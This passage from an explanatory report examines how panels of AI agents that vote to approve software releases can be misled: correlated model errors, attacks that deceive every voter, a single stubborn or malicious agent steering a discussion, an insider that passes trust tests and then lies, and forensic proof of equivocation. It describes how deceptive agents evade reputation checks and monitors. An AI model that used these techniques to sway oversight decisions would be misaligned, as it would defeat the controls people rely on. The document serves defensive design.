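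The effective number of votes is a poor guide to the rare cases in which most agents approve the same bad release. Suppose each of ten agents approves 10% of bad releases, and the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is 0.2. The panel is then equivalent to 3.6 independent agents. A shared blind spot might lead all ten to approve the same 2.2% of bad releases, while each independently approves 8% of the rest. Alternatively, the agents might find 36% of bad releases difficult, and each independently approve 28% of those and none of the others. Seven or more agents would approve about 2.2% of bad releases in the first case but only 0.25% in the second. He and Yu therefore recommend measuring how many agents approve the same bad release, rather than relying on correlations between pairs.

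Asking the same models more often doesn't solve the problem either. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five models from three families to answer each yes-or-no question 25 times, which gave 125 votes per question. They tried five ways of combining the votes, including a simple majority and giving more weight to confident answers. None consistently did better than a single answer from one model.

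They also tested whether shared knowledge explained the agreement by showing models random strings of characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D, with no right answer. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models evidently share some habits of choosing as well as some mistaken beliefs, so removing a false fact from their training data might not make their votes independent.

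None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models probably make fewer mistakes, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be more independent.

### Attacks that need no compromised voter

In February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by deceiving the people who approved its transfers. Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025) that the stolen funds were in a wallet that required three signatures. The signers used a web application from Safe, which provides such wallets. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the application. Bybit's signers reviewed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the message they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

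According to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, investigators found that the application was altered on 19 February, two days before the theft, and that the change took effect only for Bybit's wallet and one other address. Bybit said that two forensic firms found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. The attackers didn't need to break in, because the three signers gave them valid signatures.

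In the Ronin theft, the attackers held five validators' signatures, so a threshold of six would have stopped them. At Bybit, no signers were compromised (f = 0), but three honest signers were deceived (e = 3). A higher threshold would have forced the attackers to deceive more people, but anyone who used the same application would have seen the same false transfer. More signers would have helped mainly by making it more likely that one of them checked the transaction some other way.

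The signers did have another way to check. They approved transactions with hardware wallets, small devices that store signing keys, and some of these devices can display the message to be signed. An expert quoted in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, says the signers didn't verify the full details on the device. Rivas and colleagues think a careful check could have prevented the theft but would have been easy to get wrong. One field showed that the transaction would run code from another program instead of simply sending money. The rest was mostly unreadable, and Bybit had made a similar, legitimate transaction in January. Rivas and colleagues suggest using a simpler wallet that produces readable messages and having an internal service check each transaction against fixed rules.

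An AI panel could fall for the same trick. Suppose one tool shows all ten agents a proposed change and gives them the change's fingerprint to sign. An attacker who controls the tool could show them a harmless change with the fingerprint of a dangerous one. To prevent this, each agent's own software should compute the fingerprint from the files the agent has read.

The Bybit attackers changed what every signer saw. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, studied whether an attacker who knows only one agent in a group can mislead the whole group. Their method, M-Spoiler, creates misleading inputs by simulating a discussion between the known agent and a stubborn one that stands in for the unknown members. The attacker uses the stubborn agent's replies to refine the input until it works despite that agent's resistance. The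 attacker then uses the input on the known agent in the real group, and its error spreads to the others through discussion.

Liu and colleagues found that M-Spoiler misled groups more effectively than the attacks they compared it with, both on several kinds of task and against several defences. Keeping most of the panel's models secret may therefore not be enough to protect it. If the agents voted without discussion, an input designed for one of them might win only that agent's vote. But if all ten were copies of the known agent, the same input would probably fool most of them, with or without discussion.

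### How far mixing the voters helps

The obvious remedy is to use agents with different models, tools and evidence, so that one flaw or false record can't mislead them all. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) offers some of the best evidence for mixing models. It compared ways of choosing among twelve candidate answers that one model wrote for each problem. Choosing by agreement across different models beat relying on a single model's judgement on all seven benchmarks, by 1 to 27 percentage points. The paper attributes this to the models' less correlated errors, but it also found a minimum level of shared error that agreement couldn't remove.

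This success may not carry over to votes on software releases. A difficult reasoning problem can have many wrong answers, so models that get it wrong may give different answers while those that get it right agree. But when agents vote to approve or reject a release, all those that misjudge a bad one cast the same vote. This may also help explain why Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who used yes-or-no questions, found no consistent benefit from pooling models.

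In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how much pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. They tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

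A short calculation shows why the benefit was so small. If two reviewers each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, then both accept a share p² + rp(1 − p). If each accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but halving each reviewer's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. Replacing a good reviewer with a less accurate one from another family could therefore make the pair worse. The share of false claims that both reviewers accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs in the study, so a company would learn more by testing particular combinations than by counting families. These results come from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, and the effect on the models' votes could differ.

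In Kohli's results with actual votes, the three pairs with the most similar errors each paired judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.9 votes, slightly less than the full panel of nine. Nine judges with half the average correlation would be worth about 3.5 votes, but choosing judges from different companies was not enough to achieve this.

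All these studies gave every model the same questions, so they don't show how much separate evidence would help. He and Yu argue that shared evidence can matter more than differences between models. In the corrupted inventory example, ten unrelated models that trust the same false record would probably all approve the release. If four of the ten agents instead identified the database by querying the servers directly, the false record could fool at most six, one short of the threshold. But an attacker who corrupted the direct queries could block good releases by making those four agents reject them.

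A company can catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. With the models' written answers, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It misses consistent mistakes, so it probably wouldn't expose the corrupted inventory. An agent that believes the database is a test machine will agree that the release is safe and deny that it is dangerous.

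## Agents that see only part of the group

Most of the groups described so far have a gate that counts every vote, but many robot swarms and some networks of software agents do not. Each member estimates a proposal's support from the few others it hears from, and acts once its estimate passes a threshold. Biologists call this quorum sensing. The ten-agent panel would work this way if the company removed the gate and let each agent start deploying a release once 70% of the reviews it had read were favourable. An attacker could then succeed by controlling what the agents see, even if most of the group opposes the release.

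Honeybees and ants choose nests by quorum sensing. Scouts inspect possible sites and recruit others to them. Zakir and colleagues explain that the better a site seems, the more a scout advertises it, so good sites gain supporters faster. A scout can't count the whole colony, so it judges a site's support by how many other scouts it meets there. Once it meets enough of them, it helps move the colony in.

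Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi (2022), in *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem*, give simulated robots a simple way to keep such an estimate. Each time a robot receives an opinion, it updates a running number:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × opinion received

Suppose the ten agents used this rule, counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0, and acted once the estimate passed 0.7. An agent that starts at 0.5 would act after five approvals in a row. The rule doesn't record who sent each opinion, so one saboteur could send all five. Changing the weights to 0.99 and 0.01 would raise the number to 51, but a saboteur can also sway the estimate by sending more messages than everyone else. If three of an agent's nine neighbours approve, and each sends six messages for every one sent by each of the six doubters, 18 of every 24 messages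 are approvals. The estimate then hovers around 0.75, whatever the weights.

Wise and colleagues also trained robots to adjust how much weight they gave to each opinion, but this did not work significantly better than fixed weights. Counting each sender only once would probably help software agents more.

### Local majorities

Counting each sender once doesn't help if the attacker controls the agents that everyone reads. Suppose two of the ten agents are coordinators, whose reviews all the others read. The other eight work in pairs, and each also reads its partner's review. The attacker compromises both coordinators and has them approve a release that all eight honest agents would reject. Each honest agent now reads two approvals and one rejection, so it sees a majority in favour of a release that 80% of the group opposes.

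How many agents the attacker needs depends on who reads whom:

| Reviews that each honest agent reads | Compromised agents needed to show every honest agent a majority for approval |
|---|---|
| All nine others | 5 |
| The two agents beside it in a ring | 5 |
| Two coordinators and a partner | 2 |

Two approvals out of three fall just short of a 70% threshold. But if the honest agents stopped reading their partners' reviews, each would see unanimous approval.

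*The Power of Small Coalitions in Graphs*, by Bermond and Peleg, studies this problem in computer networks, where machines may correct errors by taking a majority among nearby machines because polling the whole network is slow. It shows that two well-placed machines can hold the majority among every other machine's neighbours, however large the network is. A coalition that must also hold a majority around each of its own members needs at least on the order of √n members. This result concerns the layout of the network and is separate from the √n result for a single central count. An attacker can usually ignore the extra requirement because it already controls the compromised agents.

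Bermond and Peleg prove that the attacker again needs on the order of √n agents if each honest agent also requires a majority among everyone within two steps of it. In the example with two coordinators, the whole group is within two steps of each honest agent, so each would find only two approvals out of ten. However, most of the extra reviews would have to pass through the compromised coordinators. Signatures would stop the coordinators from altering these reviews, but the coordinators could still withhold them.

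A small group can achieve more if the others keep updating their opinions. *Dynamic monopolies of constant size* (1999) considers networks in which every member repeatedly adopts the majority opinion among its neighbours. It proves that there are arbitrarily large networks in which a starting group of fixed size converts everyone. The starting group follows the same rule, so its members don't have to hold their opinion throughout.

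In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated ordinary agents, which followed the majority around them, and committed agents, which always backed one option and moved about by swapping places with their neighbours. In many settings, the committed agents eventually converted the whole population, although they lost ground in some places along the way. Conversion was faster when they moved more often. A company that rotates agents between teams could spread a compromised agent's influence in the same way, though a deadline would limit how far it got.

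### Information gerrymandering

An attacker who decides which agents read which reviews may not need to compromise any of them. Suppose five of the ten agents favour a release and five oppose it. Each agent reads three reviews, and three agents read each review, so everyone has equal influence. The five favourable reviews are therefore read 15 times in total. The attacker can assign 14 of those readings to seven agents, two each, so that all seven see a majority in favour. The other three agents see mostly or only opposition. If every agent then follows the majority it sees, the release gets its seven approvals even though only five agents originally favoured it.

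Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, named this effect after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They tested it on 2,520 people in a voting game. Each game had 24 players in two parties of 12, and lasted four minutes. Players could change their voting intentions at any time, and each saw a running poll of six others. A party won if it had more than 60% of the vote at the end, and its members then earned four times as much as the losers. If neither party passed 60%, nobody earned anything. Players therefore had a reason to back their own party, but also to switch sides if it seemed likely to lose.

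When every poll covered three players from each party, the groups reached a decision in 55% of games, and each party won about half of those. Stewart and colleagues then rearranged the polls to favour one party, without changing how many people saw each player's intentions. The favoured party averaged 57% of the vote and got as much as 67%. In another version, six of the 24 players were bots that always backed the same party and were placed where they would have the most influence. That party averaged 53% of the vote, but the increase in its wins was small enough to be due to chance.

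These averages are below the 60% needed to win, so the polls made a victory more likely but didn't guarantee it. When both parties used the same tactics, few games ended in a decision. Only 15% did when players on both sides mostly saw their own party's intentions, and none did when both sides had well-placed bots. An attacker could therefore cause a deadlock by showing members of both camps mostly agreement with their own side.

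Stewart and colleagues also simulated larger networks in which some members had far more connections than others, and found that a party could win most of the votes even when its opponents had twice as many members. The players in all these games had a financial reason to follow the crowd. An AI reviewer usually has no such reason but may follow the crowd anyway, as the experiments with colluding agents showed. The company should therefore control who can change the list of reviews each agent reads.

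### Committed minorities and critical mass

Groups also develop conventions, such as a shared name for something, through many separate interactions without a vote. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that can make a population abandon an established convention for another. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measured how the critical mass depends on where the committed agents are in the network.

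The agents played the naming game, in which two connected agents meet and each chooses one of two words. Both gain if they choose the same word and lose a little if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Agreement across the whole population often emerges, even though nothing rewards it.

Querying a language model at every meeting would have cost too much, so Passaro and colleagues used probabilities that an earlier study had extracted from four older models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4). These are the probabilities that a model picks each word after any possible set of recent meetings. In the attack experiments, 10,000 agents began by agreeing on one word, except for a committed minority that always used the other. Passaro and colleagues looked for the smallest minority that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs. They tested eleven pairs of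 words, such as "he" and "she", and tried to overturn each word in favour of the other.

The main network had hubs. About half of its agents had four or five neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100. A second network had much smaller differences. The median critical masses were:

| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
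| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the network with large hubs, an attacker would typically need to compromise about 260 of the best-connected agents, 1,600 chosen at random or 3,490 of the least-connected. In every condition tested, an attacker who targeted hubs needed no larger a minority than one who chose agents at random.

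The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely around these medians. Some of Llama's conventions collapsed with no committed agents, while in 27 conditions the committed agents had to make up at least 95% of the population. The share also depended on which word the attacker was promoting. In QwQ-32B populations where any two agents could meet, the median was 44% for displacing the word the population preferred and 23% for displacing the other word.

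Restricting who could meet whom often made an attack easier. With Phi-4, an attack using randomly placed committed agents needed 26% to 29% of the population when any agent could meet any other, but only 10% to 13% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. But Llama's preferred words were harder to displace in the restricted network, so a company can't assume either layout is safer without testing its own model.

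Restricting which agents could meet could change the outcome even without an attacker. With GPT-4o's probabilities, a population of 10,000 always settled on "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 95% of the time. For one pair of words, Llama agents always agreed with four fixed neighbours but never did without that restriction. The agreement disappeared when Passaro and colleagues kept reshuffling the neighbours, so it depended on the same agents meeting repeatedly.

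Passaro and colleagues compare their results with earlier experiments in which anyone could meet anyone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found critical masses from 2% to 67% in AI populations, depending on the model, while the critical mass in an experiment with groups of people was 25%. Shymanski and colleagues give 20% to 30% as the usual estimate.

The company cannot use these percentages to work out how many compromised voters it takes to win a formal vote. In the naming game, neither word is correct, agents do better by copying one another, and a committed minority wins by influencing others over many meetings. A vote on a release, however, has better and worse answers, happens once and counts every agent equally.

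Critical mass matters more for habits that form between votes. Agents that work together for months might come to treat a slow security test as optional because a few committed agents always skip it. A larger number of honest agents would then approve releases that had not passed the test, so the attacker would need fewer compromised votes.

### One stubborn neighbour

A panel that discusses a release for several rounds before voting can also come under the influence of one persistent member. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe these discussions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to explain how people influence one another. An agent's opinion is the probability it gives to each possible answer. After each round, it changes as follows:

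new opinion = γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current opinion + (1 − α) × average of neighbours' opinions]

Both γ and α lie between 0 and 1. A high γ means the agent holds on to what it believed before the discussion, and a high α means it is slow to change its current opinion. The average can weight some neighbours more than others.

If honest agents have no lasting attachment to their initial beliefs (γ = 0), a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually converts every honest agent it can reach, directly or through others. That agent doesn't need to be competent or trusted. Suppose all ten agents read one another, the honest ones have α = 0.5, and one attacker insists on approving a release that the other nine are certain they should reject. Each round closes one-eighteenth of the remaining gap between them and the attacker. The honest agents' probability of approving reaches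 44% after ten rounds and 90% after forty. Limiting the number of rounds would therefore reduce the attacker's influence.

An attacker can't completely take over a group whose honest agents hold on to their initial beliefs, but its influence still depends on its position. Suppose each honest agent gives equal weight to its initial belief and its neighbours' current opinions (γ = 0.5 and α = 0). If the attacker is a coordinator and the only agent the others read, the honest agents' probability of approving settles at 50%. If everyone reads everyone, it settles at 10%. If the attacker is an ordinary member that only an honest coordinator reads, it settles at 7% for the coordinator and less than 4% for the other honest agents. If the honest agents voted independently with these probabilities, the compromised coordinator would get the six honest approvals it needs in about 25% of votes, while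 the attacker in the fully connected group would get them in fewer than one in 10,000.

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. Groups of six agents, one of them malicious, discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. The attacker had instructions to defend a wrong answer but, unlike the trained insider, had no special training. Abedini and colleagues used only questions that the honest agents all got right without an attacker, and measured how often the attacker turned a correct initial answer into a wrong final one. It succeeded 65% of the time as the coordinator, 33% when all agents read one another, and 24% as an ordinary member that only the coordinator read.

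When fitted to the early rounds, the equation explained between 77% and 97% of the variation in the agents' opinions in the last three rounds, depending on the model and the type of question. The agents didn't use the equation themselves. This is good evidence that it captures how opinions spread in short discussions among these models, but it doesn't show that a ten-agent panel would have the values of γ and α used in the examples here.

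Three defences follow from the equation: add honest agents, make them more stubborn, or reduce the attention they give to the attacker. More stubborn agents also find it harder to agree when they should, so Abedini and colleagues focused on reducing attention to the attacker. They had the system's owner test each agent on ten questions with known answers and square its accuracy to get a trust score. An agent that answered 80% correctly would score 0.64. Each message then carried its sender's score, and the agents had instructions to follow the answer with the most trusted support.

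This worked against an ordinary attacker but failed badly against one that answered the test questions correctly and lied afterwards. Abedini and colleagues then also updated the scores on a random 20% of later questions. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded, averaged over the three layouts:

| Model | Ordinary attacker, no trust scores | Ordinary attacker, fixed scores | Attacker that passes the test, fixed scores | Attacker that passes the test, updated scores |
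|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Abedini and colleagues call the updates an effective countermeasure, but with three of the five models the attacker still did better than against a group with no trust scores. The scores made the attacker more persuasive, because honest agents had instructions to follow whoever scored highest. The attacker knew when the initial test was taking place, which a company could try to hide. But a patient attacker wouldn't need to know, because it could answer every question honestly until the release it cared about came up. Abedini and colleagues recognise that an attacker might target only particular decisions like this.

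### Robot swarms and drones

Stubborn robots that never change their opinion cause a similar problem for robots that copy their neighbours. Zakir and colleagues compared two rules for handling disagreement. Under direct switching, a robot adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Under cross-inhibition, which honeybees also use, a robot that hears a conflicting opinion becomes undecided, and only an undecided robot can adopt a new opinion.

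Zakir and colleagues varied the share of updates that came from sources other than ordinary neighbours, such as stubborn robots or tampered messages. When one option was 8% worse than the other, direct switching produced a stable majority for the better one only if this share was 5% or less. Above that, the swarm tended to stay divided. With cross-inhibition, the swarm could still form a clear majority at about 17%, or at about 40% if robots also became undecided after outside influence instead of switching at once.

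However, under cross-inhibition the majority sometimes chose the worse option. A stubborn minority that would deadlock a swarm without cross-inhibition might therefore lead a swarm with it to a wrong decision. Honeybees may accept this risk because a divided swarm is worse for them than a poor choice. Zakir and colleagues suggest that bees evolved a "stop signal" to keep the swarm from splitting, whereas ants lack one, possibly because a divided colony can reunite days later.

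Direct switching can also make robots act too early if they act as soon as support passes a threshold. Support in a divided swarm rises and falls at random, and may briefly pass the threshold without lasting agreement. Requiring support to stay high for some time would prevent this, but would also give an attacker more time to block the decision.

The results of 24 experiments with 50 physical robots followed the trends the model predicted. The outside influence came from robots occasionally choosing an option based on the floor tile beneath them. In the model, this is equivalent to influence from stubborn robots, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about an attack.

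Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, modelled drones that report whether something, such as a target, is present. Each normal drone either reports what it senses or, misled by its neighbours, reports the opposite. It repeatedly copies a neighbour's behaviour, judging whether that neighbour is truthful by comparing the neighbour's report with its own reading. Malicious drones reverse their reports with a fixed probability. Ren and colleagues prove that, however few malicious drones there are, most normal drones end up misled if and only if that probability is above one half.

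This result is less alarming than it sounds, because it shows only whether more than half of the normal drones are misled, not how many more. Suppose each sensor is wrong 10% of the time and the malicious drones reverse every report. With one malicious drone for every two normal ones, 69% of the normal drones end up misled. With one for every hundred, the figure is 51%. With no malicious drones, the same equation gives exactly 50%, because drones with faulty readings misjudge their neighbours and the mistakes build up. In this model, copying alone makes a majority vote useless, and the attackers only need to push the misled share above half. Ren and colleagues note that the threshold would have to be recalculated for other copying rules.

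The defence estimates how many normal drones the attack has misled at each point in time. If the estimate implies that most reports are reversed, the defence can treat a majority for "no target" as evidence that there is one. In simulations, the defence was almost always right, and its accuracy stayed above 99% when the estimates it relied on were wrong by up to 20%. Majority voting and reputation scores failed completely once the number of malicious drones crossed the threshold. But the defence needs rough estimates of how many drones are malicious and how often they lie. An attacker that suddenly changed its behaviour could throw those estimates off by much more than 20%.

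A swarm can also keep a shared record of its votes. Wise and colleagues describe an earlier system in which robots registered before the mission and then recorded their opinions on a blockchain that every robot helped to maintain. The system rejected an opinion if it was based on out-of-date records, if the robot had used up its allowance of votes, or if the robot's copy of the record differed too much from the others'. These rules prevent a robot from winning by sending more messages, but they can't be used to check whether a permitted vote is honest.

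The blockchain swarm did about as well as an ordinary swarm when there were no attackers, and better when there were. However, it made decisions more slowly, its messages were 40 times larger, and its robots needed enough computing power to maintain the blockchain. Groups of robots also sometimes formed different local opinions. These drawbacks matter less to a company whose ten agents run in a data centre, but such a company could probably use a central gate instead.

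Some designs use quorum sensing to detect compromised agents. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (Banu, 2026) tests an alarm modelled on the bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*, which releases a signalling chemical and responds when enough of it builds up. Each agent adds to a shared signal in proportion to a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the signal fades over time. The alarm sounds if the total passes a threshold that rises with group size.

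With 40% of agents compromised from the start, the alarm detected the problem 71% of the time in groups of ten and 87% in groups of twenty, with no false alarms. A majority vote, in which each agent voted for an alarm if its score was above 0.5, detected it at most 5% of the time. A rule that raised the alarm if any agent's score was above 0.5 detected every case, but gave false alarms 5% to 18% of the time when no agent was compromised.

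The majority vote was a weak baseline because Banu gave honest agents an average score of 0.15 and compromised agents 0.80. With 40% compromised, too few agents passed 0.5 to make a majority. Choosing a suitable threshold would have helped more than copying the bacterium. Under the same assumptions, a vote that needed only three agents out of ten would detect four compromised ones more than 99% of the time and give a false alarm about once in 10,000 checks.

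Banu generated all the scores from these averages, without running any language models, and so assumed that compromised agents look suspicious. An insider that behaved normally until the vote it wanted to influence would keep its score low and trigger neither kind of alarm.

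## Detecting a split quorum

An insider that behaves normally gives a monitor little evidence, but an agent that helps split a group usually has to sign two contradictory votes. Anyone who has both signed votes can prove that the agent contradicted itself.

Suppose the ten agents vote without a central gate, six approvals are enough, and an attacker controls two agents, one of which proposes releases. The proposer sends version A to four of the honest agents and version B to the other four, and each group treats its version as the only candidate. Both compromised agents then send signed approvals of A to the first group and signed approvals of B to the second. If the attacker also delays messages between the groups, each group counts six approvals, four honest and two compromised. Half of the company's servers install A and the other half install B.

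With a threshold of seven, even three compromised agents can't split the quorum, because the seven honest agents can't divide evenly between the two versions, so one version gets at most six approvals.

A single trusted gate prevents the attack at any threshold, but it becomes the attacker's best target. If the servers install whatever the gate announces, a compromised gate can announce A to half of them and B to the rest. The company can prevent this by having each server check the certificate itself. The gate can't forge the agents' signatures, so it would still need enough equivocators to produce two certificates. It could, however, block a release by discarding votes.

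Running several copies of the gate, so that one crash doesn't stop all releases, can bring the problem back. Raft and Paxos, the most common protocols for keeping such copies in step, tolerate copies that crash but not copies that send false messages. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) points out that one compromised copy can cause contradictory decisions under these protocols, and shows how to modify them so that an audit can at least prove which copy was responsible.

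### From two signatures to a proof

In He and Yu's model, each vote identifies the proposal, the evidence and the voting round. An agent may approve only one version per round, so including the round lets others recognise contradictory votes.

The agents then have to exchange their certificates, not just announce results. If one agent holds a certificate for A and receives one for B from the same round, the two certificates must share at least 2q − n signers, the same overlap that makes a split difficult. With ten agents, comparing the certificates therefore exposes at least four agents that signed both if the threshold is seven, but perhaps only two if it is six.

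*ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) calls each pair of contradictory signatures a proof of fraud. Anyone with the agents' public keys can check such a proof without trusting whoever supplied it or knowing how many agents are honest.

The proof shows what a key signed, but not why. A thief may have used the key, or an honest agent may have approved A, crashed, lost its record of the vote and then approved B when asked again. To prevent the second case, the company could make the signing software store each vote before sending it and refuse to sign another in the same round. The company shouldn't leave this to the language model, which may answer the same question differently each time.

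### Splits that span two rounds

Most voting systems start another round when one seems to have failed, and an agent may have good reason to approve A in one round and B in the next. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker can use this to split a group without any agent signing two versions in the same round.

Their example applies to ten agents with a threshold of seven, four of them compromised. In the first round, three honest agents and the four compromised ones approve A. One server receives the certificate and installs A, but the attacker delays all messages to the other three honest agents. The group then changes leader. Before proposing anything else, the new leader must collect signed statements from seven agents about which version, if any, they are already committed to. The three honest agents that missed the first round truthfully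 report that they are not committed to A, and the four compromised agents falsely report the same. Those seven statements allow the leader to propose B, which then also gets seven approvals.

The certificate for A and the statements that allowed B to proceed each have seven signers, so at least four agents approved A and then denied being committed to it. To prove this, an investigator needs the certificate and one honest agent's copy of the statements.

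Sheng and colleagues found that small details of the message format, which make no difference to safety or speed in normal use, determine whether such evidence exists. They compared versions of Castro and Liskov's system, of HotStuff, a later protocol that saves messages by not passing on the seven statements, and of Algorand, in which randomly selected committees vote. For ten agents, their results are:

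| Protocol | Honest agents whose records an investigator needs | Agents the records can prove guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Castro and Liskov, signed votes | 1 | 4 |
| Castro and Liskov, votes with shared-key tags | No number is enough | 0 |
| HotStuff, each vote gives the round of the certificate that justified it | 1 | 4 |
| HotStuff, each vote gives that certificate's fingerprint | 4 | 4 |
| HotStuff, votes give neither | All | 1 |
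| Algorand | No number is enough | 0 |

A shared-key tag proves who sent a vote only to the agent that receives it, because the receiver has the same key and could have made the tag itself. Sheng and colleagues construct two attacks that have different culprits but leave identical records, so any method that identified the culprits in one would misidentify honest agents as culprits in the other.

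Some systems also save space by merging the votes into one threshold signature, which shows that enough agents signed but not which ones. Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli (2021) note in *Polygraph* that such a signature doesn't contain enough information to identify the guilty agents. The company should therefore keep the individual signatures, or use a combined format that lists the signers.

Even with the best format, the guarantee for ten agents holds only if at most six are compromised, because seven could complete a round among themselves and leave no honest agent with a record of it. The evidence is much weaker in groups that tolerate almost half their members being compromised, which is possible when messages always arrive within a known time. Sheng and colleagues prove that in such groups an investigator can be sure of identifying at most one culprit. With nine agents and a threshold of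 five, for example, two certificates may have only one signer in common.

### Who gets the proof, and when

In Sheng and colleagues' approach, an investigator gathers records after a split. *Polygraph* is a voting protocol that delivers the proof to the participants themselves. If two honest participants reach different decisions, every honest participant eventually obtains proof against at least a third of the group (four agents out of ten), however many participants are compromised. An outsider can't have the same assurance once two-thirds are compromised, because the compromised participants can rewrite the history they show to the outsider. The company's servers count as outsiders unless they keep their own records of the votes.

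The extra messages add a tolerable overhead. On 80 machines spread across several continents, a blockchain using *Polygraph* still processed more than 10,000 transactions per second, though it was slower than a similar one without the proofs.

Civit and colleagues also prove that if a third or more of the group is compromised and message delays are unpredictable, no protocol can guarantee to expose even one culprit before the second, contradictory decision. If the decision was to delete backups, proof of guilt might arrive too late to save them.

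*Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to get this evidence, which works with any agreement protocol. After each decision, the members exchange one extra round of signed confirmations, and each acts only when it holds enough of them. An attacker can cause a split only by signing conflicting confirmations in that round, so two conflicting sets of confirmations are enough evidence, however complicated the earlier rounds were. After a split, the proof can reach every honest member in two more rounds. The design uses randomly selected committees to limit the number of messages in large groups, but ten agents could all send their confirmations to one another.

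### Telling an attack from a network failure

A network can lose, delay or repeat a signed vote, but it can't create one. If a broken connection divides the ten agents into two groups of five, neither group can reach seven approvals, and both wait. Two conflicting certificates from the same round therefore mean that at least four keys signed both, even if the network was faulty.

With a threshold of five, two conflicting certificates might have no signers in common because the threshold is too low. Something similar could happen with a threshold of seven if the company replaced several agents and some servers kept using the old list of voters.

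Silence is much harder to interpret. Civit and colleagues discuss PeerReview, an earlier system in which an auditor asks a machine for its log and reruns the program to check that the machine followed the rules. If the machine doesn't answer, the auditor can suspect it indefinitely but never prove it is at fault, because the network may just be slow. The method also relies on programs that always give the same output for the same input. An auditor could use it to check an agent's voting software, but rerunning a language model might produce a different opinion even if the original vote was honest.

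Civit, Gilbert and colleagues note in *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* that participants can expose one that fails to respond if every message is sure to arrive within a fixed time. A company might be able to set such a limit inside its own data centre. But an attacker could then make an honest agent look guilty by flooding it with work to slow it down.

This difference gives an attacker another reason to prefer blocking. In the ten-agent panel, a split leaves signed evidence against at least four agents, whereas a block may look like an outage.

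If certificates normally reach every agent within a few seconds, the company could also wait several minutes before carrying out anything irreversible and cancel the action if a conflicting certificate appears. The attacker would then have to keep the two halves apart for the whole wait. A long break in communication during that time would itself be a good reason not to proceed.

### When each member chooses whom to trust

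The overlap is easy to calculate when everyone uses the same list of voters and the same threshold. Stellar, a blockchain payment network, has no common list. Each validator's operator chooses which other validators to trust and how many of them must agree. A quorum is any group that contains enough of each member's trusted validators to meet that member's threshold.

*The Sum of Its Parts* (Florian, Henningsen and colleagues, 2020) measures the risks in such a network with two kinds of set. A blocking set has at least one member in every quorum, so it can stop all decisions. A splitting set contains every member that some pair of quorums share, so it can lead them to contradictory decisions. Suppose the smallest quorums among five validators are {0, 1, 2} and {0, 3, 4}. Validator 0 can block or split the network alone. Validators 1 and 3 can block it together, but they can't split it, because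 validator 0 belongs to both quorums and would have to equivocate. If all n members use the same list with a threshold of q, the smallest blocking set has n − q + 1 members and the smallest splitting set has 2q − n, as in the ten-agent panel.

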